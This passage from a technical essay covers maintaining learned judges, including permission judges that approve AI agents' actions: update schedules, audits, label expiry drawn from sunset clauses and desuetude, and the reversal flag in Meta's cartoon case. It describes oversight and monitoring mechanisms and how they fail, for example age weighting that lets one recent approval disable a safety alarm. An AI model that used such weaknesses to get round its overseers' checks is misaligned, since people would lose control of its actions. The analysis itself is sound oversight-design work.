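A third kind of schedule starts an update whenever the overseers change a rule. At Xiaohongshu, for instance, a policy change leads moderators to re-label the affected cases in the library that Lu and colleagues describe. This is the fastest response to an announced change, but it doesn't help if reviewers grow stricter without telling anyone. With the starting values, the three schedules compare like this:

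| What happens | Calendar, every 45 days | Audit, every 13 days | Rule-change trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers announce a change that affects 2% of cases | Average wait of 22 days, costing $20,000 | Average wait of 6.5 days, costing $5,900 | No wait |
| Reviewers make the same change without announcing it | Average wait of 22 days, costing $20,000 | Average wait of 6.5 days, costing $5,900 | No update |
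| The right answer changes on 0.01% of cases a day | Updates at the best interval | Alarm after about 180 days | No update |

The last row assumes that the audit raises an alarm only when agreement falls by 1.8 points. By then the extra errors would have cost $81,000. Updating every 45 days would have cost about $40,000 over the same period, including the updates. Errors building up before the alarm is probably also why ADWIN did so badly on gradual changes in Dasari's experiment.

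A company should therefore combine the three. Rule changes trigger an update immediately, audits catch sudden changes that nobody announced, and scheduled updates correct slow drift. If an update covers only one clause, the engineers should not restart the 45-day clock, because the judge is still drifting on the others.

The interval also has to be longer than the time an update takes. In some of Dasari's runs, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520. Only one retraining could run at a time, so the system skipped every second one. A company that schedules updates every two weeks but needs three weeks to label, train and test would likewise update its judge only every four weeks.

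Dasari found that the schedule hardly mattered if the model also learned a little from every case. None of the 54 comparisons between schedules then showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. A learned judge can't easily learn this way, because it would need a human decision on every case.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that can respond to an alarm by retraining, alerting a person or returning to an earlier version, each with its own drawbacks. Rollback helps only if the judge itself has changed. An alert is sensible when an audit shows more disagreement but nobody yet knows why, since investigating takes much fewer resources than a needless update.

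### Schedules in use

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check that Netflix used while testing a judge of recommendation explanations, the short messages that tell viewers why the service suggests a title. The judge assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people rated about 300 of them, including some that the judge had rejected. The sample deliberately favoured newly added titles. At least three people rated each sampled explanation, and the majority decided the label. This took 900 or more ratings a week, or about three days' work for one reviewer who makes 300 decisions a day.

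The judge did not have to reach a fixed score. Kong and colleagues compared both the judge and each rater with the majority label and required

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If the judge fell below the limit on any measure, the system would use the old and new labels to adjust the judge's scoring instructions, and a person would review the result before release. During the five-week online test, which involved tens of millions of members, the judge stayed above the limit on every measure in every weekly sample, including on new titles.

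Five weeks of passed checks are weak evidence that checking weekly is often enough, because the check may not be sensitive enough to detect drift. Suppose three raters agree with the majority on 90%, 94% and 98% of the explanations. The average is 94% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a judge that agrees on 86% would pass despite scoring below all three raters. The limit also drops when raters disagree more. This is fair if the week's explanations are unusually hard, but raters also disagree more when only some of them have adopted a new standard. The check could therefore be least sensitive while standards are gradually changing.

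By reading the explanations, reviewers repeatedly found problems that the scores didn't show, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians who shared a few tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the written guidelines and adjust the judge to match, so a rule change triggers the update.

Pinterest checks more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes how a language model labels a sample of the content that users saw each day. It reports that this takes about a fifteenth as long as human review and costs less than a tenth as much. By the square-root rule, if a check costs a tenth as much, the best interval is about a third as long. If a weekly figure changes by more than a set amount, the system alerts a staff member. The model then labels the same items again,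 and experts examine the violations that most affect the figure before the team accepts the change as real.

The model's labels are cheap, but they can't show that people have changed their minds. Pinterest therefore also has people check a random part of the daily sample, and it periodically tests the model on a set of expert-labelled cases. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company maintains this set. Experts regularly label new cases, and each label is tied to a fixed version of the policy. Whenever the company publishes a new version of the set, the system automatically tests both the human review teams and the models on it.

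Tian and colleagues note that engineers can change a language model's instructions in seconds, whereas retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive. If the edit costs almost nothing, most of the cost of an update comes from the human decisions needed to test it, and that cost largely determines how often the company can afford an update.

To use the experts' time well, Pinterest prefers new cases that look unlike those already in the set. This covers more kinds of content but doesn't show whether the experts would still give the same answers on the older cases.

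## Expiring old judgments, with lessons from sunset clauses, disused laws and overruled precedents

Old human decisions stay in the training set or case library after new ones are collected, and if the overseers' standards have changed, some of them keep leading the judge to the wrong answer. Legal systems have a similar problem with statutes and court decisions that remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law lapses after people have openly ignored it for a long time. Courts can also overrule earlier decisions.

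An outdated rule can do more damage in a learned judge than in a statute book. New York City bars the use of recording devices in places of public performance, and tourists who film street performers on their phones probably break this law hundreds of times a day, according to *Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022). The police leave them alone, but a learned judge trained to enforce the law would try to stop every one of them.

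### Sunset clauses and expiry dates

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 contains a well-known sunset clause. The Act required certain states and counties to get federal approval before they changed their voting rules. To decide which places needed approval, Congress used a formula based on voting tests and on registration and turnout in the 1964 election. The requirement was due to end after five years, but Congress renewed it four times:

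| Renewal | Length | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5 years | Added data from 1968 |
| 1975 | 7 years | Added data from 1972 |
| 1982 | 25 years | No new data |
| 2006 | 25 years | No new data |

Before the last renewal, Congress gathered more than 15,000 pages of evidence on whether voters still needed the protection, but it kept a formula whose newest data was 34 years old. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck the formula down for relying on outdated data, although four justices thought the evidence justified the renewal. The expiry date made Congress consider whether the law was still needed, but in the last two renewals it did not lead Congress to update the formula, which was the part ageing fastest. Other sunset clauses may have worked differently.

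Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law expire after 19 years, and the legal scholar Richard Myers has proposed a constitutional amendment that would end every American criminal law after 25. Johnson objects that legislatures would spend so much time renewing old laws that they could pass few new ones. A blanket limit would also apply to laws that nobody wants to lapse, such as those against murder.

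Both objections apply to labels. If a company has 100,000 labels and each expires after a year, reviewers would have to replace about 274 a day, which is nearly a full day's work for one person. Most of the new labels would match the old ones. The company could save time by showing reviewers the old label and asking them to confirm it, but many reviewers would probably click "confirm" without reading the case, just as users approve almost every permission prompt.

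It is better to put the expiry date on the rule and test a sample of its labels. Suppose 10,000 labels about adverts for medicines are due to expire. The rule writers first confirm that they still want the rule as written. Reviewers then judge 50 of the adverts again without seeing the old labels. If reviewers ordinarily contradict 10% of old labels, the engineers should expect about five reversals even when nothing has changed. They might renew all 10,000 labels if there are fewer than ten reversals, and otherwise have reviewers relabel the whole group. Ten or more reversals would occur only about 2% of the time if nothing has changed, but about 87% of the time if the right answer has changed on a fifth of the adverts.

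This takes 50 decisions instead of 10,000, but it can miss a change that affects only a few adverts. If the clause treats prescription drugs and vitamins differently, for instance, reviewers should sample each separately. Otherwise the company could repeat Congress's mistake and renew the whole rule without looking at the part most likely to be out of date.

A bill introduced in the Minnesota legislature proposed a milder kind of expiry. Once a statute was twenty years old, courts could revise it as they revise their own precedents. A company could treat old labels similarly. After a year, a label would still guide the learned judge if it was the only decision on that kind of case, but a newer human decision on a similar case would override it. The judge would then not lose its only guidance on a kind of case because nobody had renewed the label.

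### Laws that lapse through disuse

In West Virginia, a criminal law can lapse without an expiry date. The leading case concerned Charles Printz, a lawyer whose father's oil company had lost $395,515 to an embezzling manager. Printz offered the manager a choice between repaying the money and facing prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee wanted the court to reprimand him, and a 1923 statute appeared to make such an offer a crime. Justice Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*, held for the court that this part of the statute was no longer valid. A criminal statute may lapse if it meets three conditions:

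- It forbids only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them, and not acts that are wrong in themselves.
- People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long time.
- The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court found no reported prosecution under the statute since 1938. But Neely rejected the idea that a law lapses automatically after a certain number of years. He wrote that the state could still prosecute an axe murder even if nobody had been prosecuted for one since Lizzie Borden's acquittal. The court struck out only the part of the statute that stopped victims from seeking their money back, and the legislature could revive that part by passing it again. Demanding extra money in return for silence remained a crime.

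The same court applied the test in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003). A 1981 law required dealers who bought gold or jewels to record each purchase and report it to the police. Prosecutors in Fayette County charged a pawnshop owner under it, although the sheriff testified that he could find no record of anyone enforcing it there. The prosecution also accepted that a survey would show that no business in the county was filing the reports. This mattered because a lack of prosecutions could also have meant that every dealer was obeying the law. The court stopped the trial because the law had lapsed in Fayette County.

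Roman lawyers had noticed this ambiguity too. According to Johnson, they required both widespread public disregard of a law and a long period without enforcement. Scotland has a similar rule for Acts that its parliament passed before the union with England in 1707. The courts presume such an Act is still in force unless someone proves a contrary practice, according to a minister's 1995 answer in Hansard's *Acts of Parliaments of Scotland*. The doctrine apparently doesn't apply to later Acts. In an 1819 debate in Hansard, one member of Parliament said no writer had ever claimed it did.

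Eighty-three of these old laws were still at least partly in force, according to *Pre-1707 statutes still in force* (Records of the Parliaments of Scotland, 2017). Stevenson (2018), in *APS and asps*, describes a 1992 case in which a father needed legal authority to manage the affairs of his 23-year-old daughter, who had been seriously injured in infancy. He could find no modern remedy, so he relied on an Act of 1585. The other side argued that the Act was no longer in force, but the judge ruled that it was still valid, even though Parliament had left it alone for four centuries and few people can have needed it in that time.

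The main practical objection to desuetude is that officials may leave a law unenforced because they lack the staff or money to enforce it. Thomas (2024) notes that no state can respond to every violation, so prosecutors have to choose. *Prosecutorial Discretion, Desuetude, and a Postscript on Gravity* (2014) also treats limited resources as a key reason to regard non-enforcement as a legitimate choice and not a neglect of duty. West Virginia's third condition partly answers this objection because it requires a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement, and a backlog is not such a policy.

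Officials may also neglect a law that deserves enforcement. Johnson describes the prosecution of a restaurant in Washington, DC, for refusing to serve Black customers, which broke two laws passed after the Civil War. Nobody had enforced these laws for more than 75 years, but in 1953 the Supreme Court held that they were still valid. If long disuse had ended them, the customers would have lost their protection because earlier officials had ignored it.

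### A flag for repeated reversals

For a learned judge, the closest equivalent to a contrary practice is a series of human decisions that go against a stored one. Suppose a company's case library contains a refusal to let an agent post on its public status page. The system records what reviewers decide on similar requests when they haven't seen the judge's verdict. If at least three of the last five reviewers allowed the post, the system flags the stored refusal.

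If a reviewer contradicts a still-valid case 10% of the time, the case has about a 0.9% chance of being wrongly flagged. Checking each case once in a library of 40,000 would produce about 340 false flags. If the standard has changed and 90% of reviewers now give the new answer, the chance of a flag is about 99%. A stored refusal that nobody has needed for three years has no reversals, so it gets no flag.

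Only deliberate decisions should count as evidence that a norm has changed. If a short-staffed platform stops reviewing reports of spam for six months, the posts it leaves up don't show that spam is now acceptable. Hurried approvals shouldn't count either. If reviewers let through 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the three-in-five rule would flag a correct refusal about 98% of the time.

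A flag should therefore lead to a careful review, not automatically retire a decision. A system that retired rules after enough contrary decisions would have deleted Meta's forgotten Öcalan exception. West Virginia's third condition would have protected the exception because Meta had no policy of ignoring it. For the most serious prohibitions, such as the one on threats against children, a case should be retired only if the rule writers approve, no matter how many reversals there are.

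In a 1982 book, Guido Calabresi, then a law professor, argued that legislatures rarely repeal outdated statutes because passing any law, including a repeal, takes so much effort. He proposed that courts review statutes as they review precedents. When a statute no longer fitted the rest of the law, it would stand only if a current majority, or a body representing one, reaffirmed it. This would shift the effort from the people who want a law repealed to those who want to keep it.

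The main reply is that courts have no authority to do this. *Common Sense About Statutes* (1983) cites a review by Abner Mikva, a federal judge, who wrote that Calabresi had confused Articles I and III of the US Constitution, which establish Congress and the courts. Calabresi could answer that the legislature can reverse a court's decision to set a statute aside by passing the statute again. But if the legislature is as slow as he believes, that decision might stand for years even if most people still supported the law.

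The objection to letting a learned judge retire rules is stronger than the objection to letting a court do so, because a court at least has legal authority and publishes its reasons. Calabresi's idea is still useful for prompting the rule writers. When reviewers repeatedly reverse the judge's decisions in a group of cases, the system can send the rule writers a request to reaffirm or amend the relevant clause by a certain date. If they miss the deadline, people can decide such cases until the rule writers respond.

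### How courts and lawyers keep track of overruled cases

*LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, explains that a court overrules a decision either because it concludes that the earlier court got the law wrong or because it wants to change the law. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered the quality of the earlier decision's reasoning, whether its rule was workable, how well it fitted related decisions, what had changed since, and how far people had relied on it, but did not list the decision's age as a factor.

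An overruled decision stays in the law reports, so lawyers have to check whether a case is still good law before they cite it. They use a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. KeyCite, one of the main citators, puts a red flag on a decision that is no longer good law on at least one point. A yellow flag means the decision has had some negative treatment but has not been overruled. KeyCite also warns lawyers when a decision relies on another that is no longer valid, even if no court has mentioned the problem.

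A language model could in principle do some of this work by reading each new decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models received the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long. They had to name every case it overruled, say whether it overruled a particular case, and say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The percentages of correct answers were:

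| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The last column is weak evidence of understanding. The right answer was always "true" in the second test and always "false" in the third, so a model that always said "false" would score 0% on the second and 100% on the third, which is close to Qwen3's results.

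The models could also answer "unknown". Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 131 times and wrongly denied only five overrulings, which makes it more useful than its 42% suggests. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and wrongly denied 55 overrulings. If a company had people check every "unknown", they would have much more work with Gemini than with GPT-5 but would miss far fewer lapsed decisions.

When a ruling overruled two earlier decisions, some models named only one of them. For *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), one model found only the later decision. In a case library, the missed decision would keep influencing verdicts. GPT-5 also did much worse on overrulings from before 1882 (35%) than on those since 1954 (82%), although the older group contained only 17 pairs.

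These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. But matching a new policy to old labels is harder in one respect, because a company that amends its advertising rules rarely lists the stored cases that the amendment overturns, whereas the Supreme Court had said which decisions it was overruling.

### Linking each case to its rule

A company can avoid much of this guesswork if it stores each case with its clause identifier and policy version. When the rule writers change a clause, the system suspends every case linked to it, and reviewers decide those cases again. Like a citator, it also keeps a note of each case's status and the reason for it:

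| Status | Meaning | Does the case influence new verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The clause is unchanged, or a reviewer has confirmed the decision under the new one | Yes |
| Questioned | Reviewers have repeatedly decided similar cases the other way | Yes, but people check verdicts that depend on it |
| Suspended | The clause has changed and nobody has decided the case again | No |
| Lapsed | A reviewer has found that the decision no longer holds | No |

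A case linked to several clauses shouldn't lapse if an unchanged clause still justifies the verdict, although the company may need to correct the stored explanation.

The system should also link each clause to the definitions it uses. Otherwise new definitions, such as Meta's for "praise" and "support", could change the right answer while the stored decision still appeared current. KeyCite similarly warns about decisions that rely on invalid ones.

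These links depend on good records, and many old labels have no clause attached. Reviewers or a language model can add the missing links, starting with the rules that change most often, but a wrong link could keep an outdated case in use or suspend a valid one. The links also won't show when reviewers have grown stricter without changing the text, so the company still needs the reversal flag and regular samples.

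### Why age is a poor guide to validity

Many decisions have no link to a rule, and it is tempting to use their age instead. Economists have a model for this. In 1976 William Landes and Richard Posner proposed treating precedents as a kind of capital, like the machines in a factory. As Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, explains, they thought of precedents as producing information that becomes less valuable as society changes. In its simplest form, the model is

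K_{t+1} = (1 − δ)K_t + I_t

Here K_t is the useful stock of precedent in year t, I_t is the value that new decisions add, and δ is the share of the old stock's value lost each year. Nobody can observe this value directly, so Landes and Posner counted how often judges cited earlier decisions.

Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found that the Supreme Court's citations to one of its decisions fall by about 81% between the decision's first and twentieth years. In the federal courts of appeals, the fall is about 85%. If citations fell by a constant percentage each year, δ would be 8.4% for the Supreme Court and 9.5% for the courts of appeals, so citations would halve about every eight years in the former and every seven in the latter.

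These figures measure how often judges use a decision, not whether it is still good law. Lawyers may stop citing a decision because nobody disputes the point, or because they cite a newer case that repeats it. The Scottish Act of 1585 was 407 years old when the father relied on it, and a formula that halved its value every eight years would have reduced that value to almost nothing.

Engineers can apply the same idea to labels by giving each one a weight that falls with age. With a half-life of 180 days, a label that is a days old has the weight

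w = 2^(−a/180)

A new label has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.5 after 180 days, 0.25 after 360 days and about 0.06 after 720 days. If reviewers add the same number of labels every day, all their labels together carry as much weight as about 260 days' worth of new ones.

This works reasonably well if standards drift slowly and reviewers see every kind of case often. It fails for rare cases. Suppose an agent that helps to run a warehouse asks to turn off the ventilation alarm in a chemical store. Two years ago, reviewers refused five such requests, and the rule hasn't changed since. Last month, a reviewer let an agent turn off an alarm in an empty building, which the system treats as similar:

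| Stored decisions | Number | Age | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, chemical store | 5 | 720 days | 0.0625 | 0.31 |
| Allow, empty building | 1 | 30 days | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Age weighting makes the single approval outweigh the five refusals, so the judge approves a request it would otherwise have refused, and the agent turns off an alarm that protects people from dangerous fumes. Common cases don't have this problem because new labels constantly replace the old ones.

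Age weighting also reacts slowly to a new rule. Suppose reviewers label the same number of software installations every day, and the company then forbids all of them. After T days, the new labels' share of the total weight is

1 − 2^(−T/180)

The new labels' share of the total weight reaches one half after 180 days, so a judge that follows the majority of the weight would keep approving installations for about six months. A half-life of 30 days would cut the delay to 30 days, but a 360-day-old label would then have a weight of only 1/4,096. No half-life lets the engineers respond quickly to new rules and also keep rare old cases.

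Linking labels to rules removes this trade-off. The refusals about the chemical store keep their full weight because their clause is unchanged. The approvals of software installations lose all their weight on the day the ban takes effect, even those reviewers gave the day before.

Age still helps decide which labels to check first. Reviewers who have time to check 50 old labels a week could start with those that have gone longest without confirmation, perhaps giving priority to clauses where mistakes do the most harm. A label that passes the check gets a new confirmation date and keeps its full weight.

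### What the judge should do after a judgment lapses

When a refusal expires, a permission judge should treat the question as undecided. Under Myers's amendment, if a legislature forgot to renew its law against murder, murder would become legal in that state. A permission judge that treated every expired refusal as an approval would make the same kind of mistake.

If the current policy text clearly settles the request, a judge that reads the policy can apply it without the old case. Otherwise, the judge should pass the request to a person and hold any action that the company couldn't undo. The person's decision, with its date and clause, then replaces the lapsed one. Reviewers should also decide some of the lapsed cases again at once, without waiting for an identical request, so that the judge has current examples to follow.

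Deleting lapsed cases from the library can cause mistakes, because the judge may then rely on less similar ones. Suppose a new request resembles nine lapsed refusals and seven current approvals of a slightly different action. If the engineers have deleted the refusals, the judge finds only the approvals and allows the request. If they keep the refusals but stop counting them as votes, the judge can detect that most of the closest cases have lapsed and refer the request to a person. The company also needs the old cases to handle complaints about past decisions.

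If the judge learned its policy in training, removing lapsed labels doesn't change its judgments until engineers retrain it. Until then, they need the same kind of temporary filter as after any rule change.

### The Colombian police cartoon

A stored decision can also stay in force despite many successful appeals. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of three police officers beating someone. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta removed it 16 months later, in January 2022, because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks.

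These banks hold images that reviewers have already judged. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, describes how such systems probably work. Software turns each banked image into a short code and compares that code with the codes of images that users post. It can recognise a copy that someone has rotated or marked with a logo, but it does not take context into account, so a news report and propaganda that use the same picture both match.

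A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters such a bank, but this safeguard didn't prevent the mistake. Meta then used the bank to remove other copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210. The user in this case lost because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, a decision it later admitted was also wrong.

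Each successful appeal restored a post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. Meta's monitoring system alerted its engineers to the number of successful appeals around the time the company removed this user's post, but Meta still hadn't reviewed the image when the Board took up the case a month later. Meta then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and canceled the users' penalties.

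The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that lead to many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing mistakes, and to publish error rates for each policy. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to introduce reassessment gradually, because different teams run the banks. It expected more of them to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals so someone can check it. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep" to find patterns in the mistakes.

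Meta said that some established banks already took no more than 48 hours to flag entries with many appeals for possible review. It wouldn't promise a single time limit for all banks, and it declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of its system could mislead people. Its systems may correct some matching errors later, but the Board could reasonably reply that this hadn't happened here, even after 210 successful appeals.

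The cartoon's entry was wrong from the start. No rule had changed, so a link to the rule would not have helped, and an expiry date might have been months away. The reversal flag would have caught the error much sooner, because with 98% of appeals succeeding, the first five would almost certainly have included at least three reversals.

An outdated entry, like a mistaken one, can persist because correcting individual outcomes doesn't correct the stored decision behind them. Reviewers who reverse a verdict should therefore be able to challenge the stored decision in the same step. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended something similar for Meta's moderators, and also wanted users to be able to appeal an image's inclusion in Meta's image bank.

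Meta's unanswered alert also shows that detecting a bad entry isn't enough. Each flag needs a named reviewer and a deadline, and the judge should stop using the entry if the deadline passes. On a social network, pausing a wrongful block can mean leaving the posts up, but pausing a permission judge's refusal should send the requests to a person. Otherwise, a few careless approvals could remove a protection that the company still needs.
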